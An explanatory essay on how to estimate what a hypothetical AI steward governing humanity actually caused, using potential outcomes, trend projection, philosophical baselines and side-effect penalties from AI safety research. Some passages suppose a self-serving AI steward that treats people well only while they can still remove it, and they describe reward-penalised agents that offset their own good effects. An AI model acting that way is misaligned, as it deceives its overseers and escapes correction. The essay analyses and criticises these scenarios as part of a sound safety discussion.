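# Counterfactual baselines for crediting civilizational outcomes to an AI steward

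## Why good outcomes under an AI ruler do not speak for themselves

An AI steward is an AI system that makes most of the high-stakes decisions for a society, or for humanity as a whole. No such system exists yet, but suppose one has governed for twenty years, and people now live longer and have more money than at the start. How much of that improvement did the steward cause?

How much credit the steward deserves depends on how people would have fared over the same twenty years if it had not governed. Social scientists call this the counterfactual, and an estimate of it can serve as a baseline for measuring the steward's results. Incomes and lifespans rose in most countries through the second half of the twentieth century, under decent governments and some appalling ones, so a rise by itself is weak evidence in favour of whoever was in charge. Economists and epidemiologists estimate counterfactuals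 by, for example, projecting trends or finding comparison countries. These methods work less well when the government under study rules the whole world.

### The handover debate of autumn 2026

In the autumn of 2026, people in and around the AI companies argued publicly about whether humanity should ever transfer its big decisions to an AI, a step they call a handover. The blogger Scott Alexander defended the idea in an essay that describes several versions of it. In the one he seems to favour, titled "God", people first satisfy themselves that a godlike AI is fully aligned (roughly, that its goals are the ones they would want it to have). He would then rather let the AI choose a direction for itself and for humanity, and he suggests simply prompting it to "please arrange the world as you see fit".

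That reading of Alexander comes from one of his critics, the writer Ruxandra Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*. Her main objection concerns self-determination. Under a handover, she writes, people are comfortably maintained but no longer decide the direction of their civilisation. She finds it hard to see what democracy would mean there, or at what point most of humanity would have consented. She also asks, in a parenthesis, how anyone could determine that the AI was benevolent. Twenty years of rising life expectancy would be much weaker evidence of benevolence than many people would take it to be.

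In late November, Mills (2026) reported in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that many people inside Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, think humanity should give up some decision-making power to superintelligent systems. She summarised their reasoning as the view that once an AI can demonstrably cure diseases or prevent disasters better than any person, refusing to hand over control becomes irrational, perhaps even unethical. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied the same day that he does not believe this, and wrote that society should "never sacrifice legitimacy or self-determination at the altar of efficiency or ...". Castro (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* that Amodei compared the question to the old argument over autocracy, in which faster and more efficient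 decisions do not justify giving up self-rule. He is more open to letting an AI carry out a particular task from start to finish, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug.

Observers disagree about whether to believe Amodei's denial that he supports handover. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, found it consistent with everything else Amodei has said in public. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, thinks support for handover is a reasonable inference from Amodei's writing and from more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders. OpenAI's leadership also came out against handover, in *People must remain in control of the future*. It is hard to know how many people support handover, but one writer, Teslo, estimated 30 to 40 percent of the AI safety community. Some people who expect a handover don't welcome it. The Harvard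 Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects "Silent Consensus" That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) reported that Ball, who opposes handover, told a Harvard audience that people in the industry share an intuition that AI rule is inevitable.

### Two outcomes, one of them missing

The argument that Mills reported depends heavily on the word "demonstrably," so it helps to write down what someone would have to demonstrate.

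Pick a measure of how people are doing, such as average life expectancy twenty years after the handover, and call it Y. There are two values of Y to think about. Y(steward) is the value if the steward governs for those twenty years. Y(alternative) is the value if it does not, and something else happens instead. The effect of stewardship is the difference:

effect = Y(steward) − Y(alternative)

"Something else" could be a humanity without advanced AI, one that uses AI as a tool, or one of several other alternatives, and the effect depends on which we choose. For now, the alternative only needs to be one definite course of events.

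The notation goes back to the statistician Jerzy Neyman in the 1920s, and Donald Rubin extended it in the 1970s to studies without random assignment. The two values are called potential outcomes because, before the decision, either could come about. After the decision only one does, and in 1986 the statistician Paul Holland named this the fundamental problem of causal inference. Better record-keeping would not help, because even a perfect archive of the steward's twenty years, including every hospital visit and pay slip, would give the exact value of Y(steward) but contain no observation of Y(alternative).

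What people would have instead is a memory of how things were before. So they would be tempted to credit the steward with the whole change since the handover. That change has two parts:

Y(steward) − Y(before) = [Y(steward) − Y(alternative)] + [Y(alternative) − Y(before)]

The observed change in an outcome is the steward's effect plus whatever would have changed anyway. Suppose life expectancy was 73 at the handover and is 85 two decades later, a gain of twelve years. If people governing themselves would have reached 80, the steward added five years and the other seven would have come anyway. If they would have reached 85, it added nothing. If they would have reached 90, life expectancy is five years lower because of the steward, even though people saw it rise over those two decades. Historians living under the steward would find the same records in all three cases.

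### How a drug trial gets around the problem

Medicine has the same difficulty with every patient. When a man takes a pill and gets better, nobody can observe how he would have done that week without it. Doctors still find out which drugs work, but their method depends on things that a steward's subjects would not have.

In 1948 Britain's Medical Research Council published a trial of the antibiotic streptomycin in 107 patients with tuberculosis of the lungs. Patients were randomly assigned, 55 to streptomycin and bed rest and 52 to bed rest alone, the ordinary treatment. After six months, X-rays showed some improvement in 38 of the 55 streptomycin patients, or 69 percent. If the doctors had given everyone the drug, they would have had only that figure, and they might well have credited streptomycin with all of the improvement. But 17 of the 52 patients on bed rest alone, or 33 percent, had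 improved too, so nearly half of the apparent success would probably have happened without the drug. Streptomycin still had a large effect, and 4 patients in that group died, compared with 14 in the other.

The comparison works because patients were assigned at random. If doctors choose who gets a new drug, they may give it to the sickest patients, or to those most likely to recover, and then the two groups differ before treatment begins. A random draw is unrelated to how ill a patient is or to anything else about them. So the patients on bed rest show, on average and apart from chance differences, what would have happened to the streptomycin patients without the drug. Those chance differences shrink as the groups grow, and with four times as many patients, the typical error they cause falls by about half.

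The trial never supplies the missing observation for any one patient, so no one can say which of the 38 would have improved on bed rest alone. It gives the average effect across many patients, which is usually enough for a doctor deciding what to prescribe next year.

We cannot estimate a steward's effect by comparing average outcomes between worlds with and without one, because we have only one world. Even if humanity decided on a handover by a fair coin toss, one group would contain one world and the other would contain none. Observing eight billion people over twenty years would not supply the missing comparison if the steward governed all of them, because every observation would belong to Y(steward), the outcome under the steward.

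People often learn about causes without a control group, by changing something and then changing it back. Someone who flips a light switch and sees the lamp come on can flip it back, see the lamp go out, and conclude that the switch controls the lamp. Holland pointed out that this reasoning assumes that the lamp would have stayed dark if left alone, and that having been on for a moment doesn't change how it behaves afterwards. These assumptions are safe for a lamp but very unlikely to hold for a civilisation. Humanity would change over twenty years even without a steward. And if people took power back from a steward to see what happened, they would still have the steward's medicines and power stations, and perhaps very little practice at governing, so their results would not show how they would have done if they had never given power up.

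Having one world rather than many patients also limits a favourite analogy of handover's supporters, the self-driving car. Mills reports their argument that once statistics show autonomous vehicles are safer than human drivers, it makes sense for humans to drive much less, or not at all. This reasoning works for cars because many of each kind share the same streets in the same weather, so an analyst can compare their crashes per million miles even without random assignment. No one will have such figures for catastrophes per million years in worlds with and without a steward. The analogy supports handing over tasks that have many instances, one task at a time and with records kept, which is fairly close to what Amodei says he favours. It gives much less support to handing over the government of everyone at once.

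### Improvement, causation and benevolence

Someone who praises a steward for twenty good years may be making any of three claims, which are easy to confuse. The weakest is that things improved, which ordinary statistics can establish if someone other than the steward can check them. A stronger claim is that the steward caused the improvement, and supporting it requires an estimate of Y(alternative). The strongest is that the steward is benevolent, meaning that it governs as it does because this is good for people, and would continue to do so even if that stopped suiting its other goals.

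Suppose we settled the second claim by learning that Y(alternative) was 80, so the steward did add five years to the average life. That would still leave open whether the steward was benevolent.

Good outcomes under an AI steward would not show that it cares about people, for a reason that has little to do with AI. A dairy farmer who calls the vet and keeps the barn warm greatly improves his cows' health, and he does it for the milk. Adam Smith wrote in 1776 that we owe our dinner not to the benevolence of the butcher, the brewer or the baker, but to the fact that feeding us pays. An AI steward might likewise keep people healthy because it needs their labour, because healthy people don't revolt, or as a side effect of running an efficient economy for some other purpose. In each case the improvement in health would be real and the steward would have caused it.

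A steward's good intentions also do not establish that it improved outcomes, since it could mean well and have no effect or do harm. Benjamin Rush, the best-known physician in Philadelphia, stayed in the city through the yellow fever epidemic of 1793 at great risk to himself, but he bled his patients heavily, which almost certainly harmed them.

Good results are some evidence of good intentions, but how much depends on what a steward with other intentions would have done in the same position. An observer might think it equally likely that the steward is benevolent or that it is self-serving but still depends on human cooperation. She estimates that a benevolent steward would bring about twenty good years with probability 0.9. A self-serving one would have strong reasons to do the same, so she gives it 0.8. After twenty good years, her probability that the steward is benevolent should rise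 from 50 percent to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.8), or about 53 percent. The numbers are invented, but in general, the more a self-serving steward stands to gain from treating people well, the less good treatment reveals about a steward's intentions.

More years of good outcomes under the same conditions would help less than one might hope, because the two kinds of steward differ in how they would act in circumstances that haven't come up. For example, keeping people alive might take far more resources, or people might lose the ability to switch the steward off. An effect measured over twenty years applies only to the conditions of those years. If people could remove the steward throughout that time, even a very good record is evidence only of how it behaves when they can.

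The choice of Y matters too. A steward could raise life expectancy and income while taking away things that people value but nobody thought to measure, and a benevolent ruler would presumably care about those as well. Self-determination is the obvious example, and Teslo and Amodei base their objections on it. Those objections don't depend on the size of the effect. If Amodei's comparison with autocracy is right, a handover would be wrong even if the steward had lengthened every life on Earth out of pure goodwill. Under Alexander's favoured version, people would satisfy themselves about alignment before handing anything over, so twenty years of results would come too late to inform that decision. The people in Mills's report most need an estimate of the effect, because they would hand over control once an AI demonstrably does better than any person. That standard is fairly clear for a cancer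 drug, but it is unclear what a steward governing the world would have to be better than.

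## Which alternative the steward should be compared with

Supporters of a handover say an AI should govern once it does better than people. They could mean people as they are on the day of the handover, or people twenty years later with AI systems working for them. A steward could easily govern better than the first group but worse than the second, so anyone who says it improved the world has to specify the alternative.

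### Five candidates

This example returns to the steward under which life expectancy rose from 73 to 85 in twenty years. It assumes we somehow know what life expectancy would have been by the same date under each alternative. The figures below are invented.

| Compared with | Life expectancy | Steward's difference | What the difference measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| The world at the moment of handover | 73 | +12 | Whether life got longer |
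| Unaided-human baseline (people govern themselves without advanced AI) | 78 | +7 | What advanced AI and rule by AI added together |
| Human-led baseline (people govern themselves and use AI as a tool) | 87 | −2 | What handing over the decisions added |
| A different steward | 89 | −4 | Whether people picked the right AI |
| The best feasible arrangement | 92 | −7 | How much the steward left undone |

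The steward's record is the same in every row, but it goes from benefactor to burden between the second row and the third. The seven-year gain over unaided humanity has two parts:

85 − 78 = (87 − 78) + (85 − 87) = 9 − 2

In this example, AI used as a tool would have added nine years of life, but AI as steward added seven. Someone who compared the steward only with unaided humans would credit it with those seven years and miss that handing over the decisions had shortened lives by two years.

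The human-led figure could also be well below 78 if, as many supporters of a handover expect, people with very powerful tools do something terrible with them. How to estimate that figure, by projecting trends or combining comparison countries, is a separate problem. The human-led baseline is usually the right one for someone deciding whether to hand over control, because the AI already exists by then and people who refuse to be ruled by it can still use it to design drugs. The unaided-human baseline matters more for the earlier decision of whether to build advanced AI at all.

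A steward's shortfall from the best feasible arrangement is hard to interpret. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) points out that theoretical work on AI safety often measures an agent against the best possible result, and that an agent can fall short of the best and still do a lot of good. If we knew only that the steward came seven years below the maximum, we couldn't tell whether people should be grateful or alarmed. Measuring from the worst case has the opposite defect, because the worst case is what a capable and malicious agent would do, and nearly any steward does better than that.

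Marklund and colleagues draw the line between benefit and harm at what they call baseline value, the value people would get if no one deployed the agent. That is the right idea, but it doesn't settle whether to use the second or third row of the table. Without the agent, people would carry on with whatever they have, and the baseline depends heavily on whether that includes other AI systems.

### What people have already done with AI as a tool

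In mathematics, the unaided-human and human-led baselines already give different results. Mathematicians tried and failed for more than 160 years to prove Bernhard Riemann's 1859 hypothesis about the distribution of prime numbers (Yates 2026, *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*). On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof he had found working with Claude. It runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. According to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams 2026), independent mathematicians reported the next day that several proof-checkers had confirmed it.

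There had been many smaller results in the months before. In May an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample to a conjecture about distances between points that Paul Erdős made in 1946. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* describes the conjecture as both simple to explain and mathematically deep. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* includes a general theorem on quantum parallel repetition, which concerns what happens when two players play many copies of a quantum game at once. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen (2026) wrote about seeing the theorem appear after he had spent a couple of years of graduate school on the subject and done some of the work he is proudest of in that area.

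Without advanced AI, humanity would still have had no proof of the Riemann hypothesis by late 2026, and nobody knows when it would have found one. Humanity has the proof now because it used AI, and it has not handed over its government. Suppose a steward had taken power in 2025 and published the same proof a year later. Its admirers would have said, correctly, that people had failed to prove the hypothesis for 166 years. They would probably also have used the proof to argue for the handover, though people could have had the proof without giving up power.

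The gap is almost certainly much smaller elsewhere. Mathematics is close to the best case for AI as a tool, because a proof needs no clinical trial or building permit and a computer can check it. Life expectancy depends on many things that change only as fast as hospitals and legislatures act. Even in mathematics, people gained less understanding than the list of theorems suggests. They now know that the Riemann hypothesis is true without really knowing why. Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, notes that the proof has no human-readable version and that Alpöge's attempt to produce one passed 250,000 pages.

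### Nozick, Cohen and the unowned field

Philosophers have argued for decades about a similar choice of baseline for property rights. John Locke held in the seventeenth century that a person may take land out of the common stock if he leaves "enough and as good" for others. Nozick (1974), in *Anarchy, State and Utopia*, keeps a version of this condition, usually called the Lockean proviso. In his version, taking an unowned thing does not create a permanent property right if people who can no longer use it are worse off than if it had stayed open to everyone. The owner of the only water hole in a desert therefore can't charge whatever he likes. Nozick says this baseline is so low, compared with what a society with private property produces, that the question of a violation comes up only in catastrophes and desert-island cases.

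In *Self-Ownership, World-Ownership, and Equality*, Cohen (1986) argues that the proviso is far too easy to satisfy. In his example, A and B live off land that either may use. A gets m bushels of wheat and B gets n. Then A takes all the land, or enough of it that B can't live off the rest, and offers B a wage of n + p bushels to work it, where p is zero or more. B accepts because the alternative is to starve. A is a good organiser, so output rises, and A ends up with m + q bushels, where q is larger than p. B has at least as much wheat as before, so the proviso is satisfied.

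But B could have taken the land instead. If B organises as well as A does, B would have ended up with n + q and A with m + p, so A has the bigger gain only because A moved first. B may even have held back out of consideration for A. If B is a much better organiser, both would have had more wheat under B than they have now, yet the proviso still entitles A to keep B from taking over the land. Cohen adds a worse case, in which only B has any talent for organising and A contributes nothing except taking the land. A tells B to design an efficient division of labour and pays the same wage.

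In the case of an AI steward, the power to govern takes the place of the land, and the steward takes the place of A. If we compare the steward only with a world where nobody organises anything, a mediocre steward passes, even when another steward or people themselves would have done better for everyone. The version where B has all the talent applies too, because a steward could take charge of human scientists and their AI tools and get credit for discoveries they would have made anyway.

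Nozick has a good answer, which is that a complaint of harm needs a loss, and A took away nothing that B would otherwise have had. Someone else might have done better at nearly everything anyone does, and we don't usually call that an injury. Cohen concedes that once we include every alternative that it would be arbitrary to leave out, someone would have been better off under one of them, so practically no economic system passes the test, including socialism. He concludes that we should stop testing economic systems this way, and thinks John Rawls's difference principle is a more workable test. It requires only that the worst-off people under a system be no worse off than the worst-off people, whoever they are, would be under any alternative.

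Nozick's baseline can also rise over time, so it is less primitive than Cohen's field suggests. Nozick argues that an inventor deserves a patent. But someone else would probably have come up with the invention later, so he thinks the patent should last roughly as long as that would have taken. The same rule works well for a steward. If a steward cures a disease in year five that people would have cured in year fifteen, it should get credit for the people it saved in those ten years, but not for anyone saved after that.

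Cohen still seems right that one low baseline isn't enough. He would exclude some alternatives, such as a society in which everyone is the slave of its tallest member, but self-government with AI tools belongs in the comparison because it is what people would be giving up. He also considers the possibility that A and B owned the land jointly from the start, which matters more for government than for wheat. B could then refuse A's plan, even though it would make B richer, and hold out for better terms. People who think that the power to govern belongs to everyone jointly will say that they can likewise refuse a handover to the steward, whether or not it would make them better off.

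### Credit for two centuries of progress

Mathias Risse and Thomas Pogge disagreed about how to judge something closer in scale to a steward, the global order of sovereign states and bodies such as the United Nations and the World Bank. Risse, in *Do We Owe the Global Poor Assistance or Rectification?*, credits that order with enormous progress. He reports that the share of the world's people living on less than the equivalent of a dollar a day fell from 75 percent in 1820 to slightly more than 20 percent by about 2000. Between 1950 and 1999, average life expectancy rose from 49 to 66 years, and infant deaths fell from 156 to 54 per thousand births.

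He considers the objection that we should compare the present with a world that Europeans never conquered, and answers that nobody can say anything useful about such a world. Researchers can study how Poland would have developed outside the European Union because there are similar countries to compare it with. For the global order, he writes, "We only have this one world to work with." He therefore thinks we can only compare the order with the past, and it has done very well by that comparison.

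The change since 1820 doesn't become the global order's effect just because it is the only number available, though Risse is right that nobody can observe that other world. His argument works better as a claim about the burden of proof. He considers Black Americans under Jim Crow, the segregation laws of the American South, who arguably lived better in 1950 than in 1850. He agrees that they owed segregation no gratitude, but says segregation differs from the global order because we can point to one group holding another in an inferior position. He thinks the order's record should count in its favour until someone identifies a comparable wrong in it.

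Pogge replies in *Baselines for Determining Harm* that he compares the present with a just global order, not with the past or an unconquered world. On his account, the global order harms the poor if they are worse off than anyone would be under a just order, which must at least fulfil human rights as far as is reasonably possible. He asks us to imagine that in the United States in 1845 a shrinking share of people were enslaved, and that those who still were ate better and were whipped less. These improvements would not have weakened the slaves' claim to be free. Progress can even strengthen a complaint, because a richer world could end severe poverty more cheaply. He puts the cost at about 1 percent of the global product. He readily accepts Risse's scepticism about history without conquest, because if we don't know how the poor would have fared, that history can't be used to excuse the present.

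This seems decisive against treating improvement as proof that no one is being harmed. It is less clear that Pogge's own baseline, a just order, measures harm. Patten, in *Should We Stop Thinking about Poverty in Terms of Helping the Poor?*, argues that Pogge has to choose between two versions of this baseline. A just order could mean fair international rules on trade and finance, but then many people would stay poor because their own governments would still fail them. Or it could mean an order in which nobody is avoidably poor, but then all avoidable poverty counts as harm by definition, and "harm" includes failing to help.

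Pogge's best answer is that an institution owes more to the people it is imposed on than a passing stranger owes them, and a world steward would be imposed about as fully as any institution could be. His baseline is then useful for deciding whether a steward treats people justly, but not for measuring how much the steward changed their lives. If a steward added ten years to the average life but kept a tenth of humanity in misery that it could easily end, those people would still have a serious complaint against it.

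### Doing nothing as a baseline

AI researchers have had to write their baselines into formulas. They wanted to train agents that do a task without wrecking things nobody thought to mention, such as a vase on the shortest path across a room. One approach subtracts a penalty from the agent's reward:

total reward = task reward − β × d(current state, baseline state)

Here d measures how far the world is from some baseline state, and β sets the weight given to that distance. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) tested three baselines in tiny simulated worlds, and the simple version of each failed differently.

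The starting-state baseline is the world as it was when the agent was switched on. In one test, a dish of sushi moves along a conveyor belt towards a hungry person, and the agent only has to walk to a goal. The agent is penalized for irreversible changes from the baseline, including the person eating the sushi, so it takes the dish off the belt. A steward that had to keep the world close to how it was on handover day would have a similar reason to stop people from changing it.

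The inaction baseline is the world as it would have been if the agent had done nothing from the start. With this baseline, the agent leaves the sushi alone, since the person would have eaten it anyway. But in another test, the belt carries a vase that will break when it reaches the end, and the agent earns its reward for lifting the vase off. The vase would have broken without the agent, so an intact vase counts as a departure from the baseline. The agent therefore collects its reward and puts the vase back on the belt, which researchers call offsetting. A steward would do the equivalent if it ended an epidemic and then brought deaths back up to the expected number. The mistake is to penalise every difference from the baseline, good or bad. Someone judging a steward can use the inaction baseline safely, as long as they also say which differences are improvements.

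The stepwise inaction baseline is what would have happened if the agent had done nothing instead of its latest action. The agent is penalized for each change only once, so it gains nothing by putting the vase back. However, a simple version of this baseline misses delayed damage. If the agent places a vase on the belt, the vase will later break whatever the agent does at that moment, so the break isn't counted. Krakovna and colleagues fix this by simulating what follows from each action if the agent then stays idle. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) points out that the stepwise baseline still discourages all offsetting, including the useful kind. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, give the example of an agent that opens the front door to go shopping. The wind could blow in and knock over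 a vase, so we want the agent to close the door behind it. But the agent was already penalized for the broken vase when it opened the door, and closing the door doesn't cancel that penalty.

Lindner and colleagues also observe that doing nothing is sometimes disastrous. If an agent is driving a car on a highway and stops acting, the car will probably crash. Similarly, suppose a steward has run the power grid and the hospitals for ten years, and each January someone estimates what would happen if it did nothing until December. The estimated outcome will be catastrophic every time, so the steward will seem to prevent a catastrophe every year. But people would have been running these systems themselves if the steward hadn't taken over. A comparison that starts at the handover, with people still in charge, avoids giving the steward this undue credit.

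Doing "nothing" could mean that the steward was never installed or that it sits idle. These alternatives differ because people who expect an idle steward to step in will prepare less. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), a paper on pricing the risks of AI agents, has the contract specify the "no action" alternative so that an operator can't pick a convenient one afterwards.

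### Two human baselines after the handover

Twenty years after a handover, the steward can be compared with two human alternatives, which may differ greatly. One is a humanity that never handed over power and has spent those years governing itself, making mistakes and learning from some of them. The other is the humanity that did hand over power and now takes it back, with hardly anyone under fifty who has ever run anything important.

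Suppose that five years from now life expectancy will be 86 if the steward stays, would be 80 if people took over today, and would have been 89 if they had never handed over control. The handover and an abrupt reversal could then both be mistakes. People deciding whether to remove the steward need to compare 86 with 80, at least for the near term, since they might relearn how to govern if given longer. People deciding whether it deserves credit need to compare 86 with 89.

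Confusing these baselines would overstate a steward's contribution more every year. Heydari (2026) shows how in *Adaptive Complementarity in Human–AI Systems*. In the paper's example, people working with AI score 90 and people working alone score 80. Later the assisted score falls to 85, and the unassisted score falls to 70 because people are out of practice. AI's advantage grows from 10 points to 15, although both scores are worse. A steward's lead over its subjects could likewise grow because the subjects were getting worse at governing. The steward would have partly caused that decline, so the decline should count against it.

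There is some evidence that relying on AI leaves people less skilled. In a field experiment by Bastani and colleagues that Heydari describes, students with an ordinary GPT-4 chat interface did better while they had it, but after it was taken away they did worse than students who had never used it. A tutoring version built on the same model, with guidance from teachers, largely avoided the loss. Schoolwork is very different from running a country, but the tutoring result suggests that a steward could keep people in practice by leaving them real decisions to make. Asking them to comment on its proposals probably wouldn't be enough, since people learn to judge a difficult plan partly by making and carrying out plans of their own.

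Humanity might also stop learning if it never handed over control. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control of their economies, cultures and states without any formal handover, because competition rewards whoever delegates more to AI. People and firms also have less reason to invest in skills they expect AI to take over, so those skills may start to fade before the AI is ready. Anyone using a human-led baseline therefore has to specify how many decisions people still make themselves. If people merely approve whatever their AI systems recommend, the baseline is close to another AI steward.

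Kulveit and colleagues would also measure humanity's ability to direct resources towards its own ends, besides how well people live. In one of their scenarios, the economy booms and people stay rich in absolute terms, but nearly all economic activity serves purposes that people didn't choose. They write that losing this ability would mean an enormous loss of human potential, even if quality of life never fell below today's level.

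Potential is hard to measure, but the research on side effects has a rough formula for something like it. Krakovna and colleagues call it relative reachability. For every possible state s of the world, take R(baseline; s), which is how easily the agent could get to s from the baseline state, and R(now; s), which is how easily it could get there from the present one. Then average the losses over all N states:

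loss = (1/N) × Σ max(R(baseline; s) − R(now; s), 0)

The formula counts only the futures that have become harder to reach. A steward's defenders could fairly object that it gives no credit for futures that become easier to reach, such as the many that a cure for ageing would open up. It matters more whose reach the formula measures. In the simulated worlds it is the agent's, and by that standard a powerful steward would lose very little potential. The loss that worries Kulveit and colleagues appears only if R measures what people could bring about by their own decisions, because a steward could put far more futures within its own reach while leaving people able to choose almost none of them.

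## Projecting the human trend forward

The simplest way to estimate how people would have fared without a steward is to extend the trend from before it took over. Suppose life expectancy was 73 at the handover and had been rising by 0.35 years a year. If that trend had continued for twenty years, life expectancy would have reached 80. If it actually reaches 85 under the steward, we would credit the steward with the five-year difference. This method needs only old records, and it is probably what most people would do in their heads. But it assumes that life expectancy would have kept rising at the same rate for all twenty years.

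### Level and slope

Statisticians call the formal version an interrupted time series. An analyst fits a line to the years before the handover, extends it over the years after, and treats the gap between that line and what happened as the steward's effect. A single regression does all of this. *The performance of interrupted time series designs*, which applies the method to learning lost in school closures during the COVID-19 pandemic, gives the standard form:

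Y = β0 + β1·T + β2·X + β3·T·X + ε

Here T is the number of years since the handover (negative for earlier years), and X is 0 before the handover and 1 after it. β0 is the level that the old trend had reached at the handover, and β1 is the old slope. β2 is any sudden jump, β3 is the change in slope, and ε covers the year-to-year scatter. To get the baseline, the analyst sets X to 0 for the years after the handover, which leaves β0 + β1·T. Subtracting that from the fitted outcome gives

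effect after T years = β2 + β3·T

In the example, β0 is 73 and β1 is 0.35. If life expectancy jumped by one year right after the handover and then rose by 0.55 years a year, β2 is 1 and β3 is 0.2. The effect after twenty years is 1 + 0.2 × 20 = 5 years.

Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini (2016), in *Interrupted time series regression for the evaluation of public health interventions*, recommend interrupted time series for measures that begin at a clearly defined time. A formal handover would have a date, but if people lose control in the way Kulveit and colleagues describe, by delegating a little more each year, there is no obvious place to split the series. Researchers should also decide in advance whether they expect a jump, a change of slope or something else. Lopez Bernal and colleagues say that many skip this step, which leaves an analyst free to try every version and report the one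 that makes the steward look best. Each year also tends to resemble the last (autocorrelation), so forty years of records hold less information than forty independent measurements, and the ordinary formulas usually make an effect look more certain than it is.

Even a careful projection can give the wrong answer, because the usual error bars reflect only how widely the early years scatter around the line. They leave out the possibility that people would have started doing things differently. If humanity had found a way to raise life expectancy by 0.6 years annually instead of 0.35, life expectancy would have reached 85 without the AI steward.

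### How well past growth predicts later growth

A national economy's past growth is a poor guide to its future growth. Pritchett and Summers (2014), in *Asiaphoria Meets Regression to the Mean*, compared the growth of income per person from one decade to the next in up to 142 countries. The correlation between adjacent decades ranged from 0.24 to 0.36, so growth in one decade accounts for only 6 to 13 percent of the variation in the next. Growth in the 1970s had no correlation with growth in the 2000s.

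This is regression to the mean, the tendency of an unusually good or bad period to give way to a more ordinary one. In their data, the best guess for the coming decade keeps only about 0.3 of a country's distance from the average:

predicted growth = average + 0.3 × (recent growth − average)

If average growth is 2 percent and 0.3 of a country's gap from that average persists, a country that has been growing at 8 percent should expect about 3.8 percent. Extrapolation assumes that the whole gap persists. Pritchett and Summers offer little theory of why fast growth slows: "Mainly, because that is what rapid growth does."

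They applied this to China, where income per person had grown by 9.7 percent a year between 2000 and 2010. If that growth continued, the economy would grow from $8.9 trillion in 2013 to $60 trillion in 2033. With ordinary regression to the mean, it would reach only about $20 trillion. One of their regressions predicted growth of 5.0 percent a year for the first decade, and the actual figure was between 5 and 6 percent. If an AI steward had taken over China in 2013, anyone extrapolating the old trend would have blamed it for a loss of about four points of growth a year, nearly all of which would have happened anyway.

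Professional forecasters make a milder version of the same mistake. Pritchett and Summers found that the International Monetary Fund's (IMF) growth forecasts for 2014 to 2018 preserved 48% of the differences in countries' past growth, while the comparable historical figure was 26%. An IMF article also reports that long-term forecasts have repeatedly been too optimistic. A baseline taken from such forecasts would tend to make a steward look worse than it was.

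Extrapolation sometimes works very well. Pritchett and Summers used only Danish data from 1916 and earlier to project Denmark's income per person in 2010, and were off by little more than 1 percent. They explain that Denmark was already growing at close to the average rate, so extrapolation and regression to the mean gave nearly the same answer. The world as a whole is more like Denmark than like China, because its growth rate must be close to the world average. Extrapolation is therefore more reasonable for a steward that governs everyone than for one that governs a single booming country. But the world's average growth rate can change too, and for most of history it was close to zero.

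### The range of forecasts after thirty years

Christensen, Gillingham and Nordhaus (2018), in *Uncertainty in Forecasts of Long-Run Economic Growth*, give a median forecast that world income per person will grow by 2.1 percent a year between 2010 and 2100, with a standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points. They note that this is substantially more uncertainty than existing forecasts imply.

If we treat the forecasts as normally distributed, 90 percent of the probability lies within 1.645 standard deviations of the median:

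2.1 ± 1.645 × 1.1 = 0.3 to 3.9 percent a year

We can use this range as a baseline for the thirty years after a handover. That is only an approximation, because the published spread describes an average over ninety years, and the spread over thirty could be somewhat wider or narrower. Compounding the growth rates gives these incomes:

| Forecast without a steward | Growth per year | Income after 30 years (start = 100) |
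|---|---|---|
| Bottom of the 90 percent range | 0.3% | 109 |
| Median | 2.1% | 187 |
| Top of the 90 percent range | 3.9% | 316 |

A steward would have to more than triple world income in thirty years to exceed this range. That would make people 69 percent richer than in the median forecast and require growth to be 1.8 percentage points higher every year. Raising growth from 2.1 to 3.1 percent would be a huge achievement and would make people about a third richer than in the median forecast, but by these figures they had an 18 percent chance of doing at least that well without a steward. A steward could also leave people 40 percent poorer than in the median forecast without income falling below the range.

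Even a steward that added 1.8 points a year to growth would push income above the range only about half the time, when growth without it would have been at or above the median. If growth would otherwise have been 1 percent, the steward would raise it to 2.8 percent, which is still inside the range. To have a 95 percent chance of exceeding the range, the steward would have to add about 3.6 points a year, considerably more than the total growth rate in the median forecast. A steward whose results stay inside the range may therefore still have done a great deal of good or harm.

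Better statistics probably won't narrow the range much. Lunsford and West (2026), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Some Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts*, looked for models with well-calibrated ranges, where a 90 percent range contains the outcome about 90 percent of the time. For variables that drift without returning to a fixed level, a random walk did reasonably well at both 10 and 25 years. In a random walk, each year's surprise has a permanent effect, so the range widens with the square root of time and is five times as wide after 25 years as after one. Simple models can therefore give well-calibrated ranges, but these are wide over the periods that matter for judging a steward.

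### The Millennium Development Goals

Many health statistics change more smoothly than incomes, so projections from their trends are more likely to be accurate. The closest thing to a worldwide test involves the Millennium Development Goals, the targets the United Nations set at the start of the century for poverty, health, schooling and the environment by 2015. McArthur and Rasmussen (2017), in *Change of Pace*, asked whether the goals had made any difference, and published revised results the following year.

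*Change of pace* compares trends before and after 2000 in three ways. It counts the countries that made faster progress after 2000, uses t-tests to check whether the average rate of progress across countries changed by more than chance would explain, and estimates how many more lives were saved than if earlier trends had continued. The revised version puts that number between 20.9 million and 30.3 million, about two-thirds of them in sub-Saharan Africa. It also estimates that at least 74 million more children finished primary school.

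Child survival improved enough faster after 2000 that the change is visible without a statistical test. According to McArthur's earlier *Seven Million Lives Saved*, the death rate of children under five in the developing world fell by 50 percent between 1990 and 2013, and 40 percent between 2000 and 2013. That implies a fall of roughly 2 percent a year in the 1990s and 4 percent a year afterwards.

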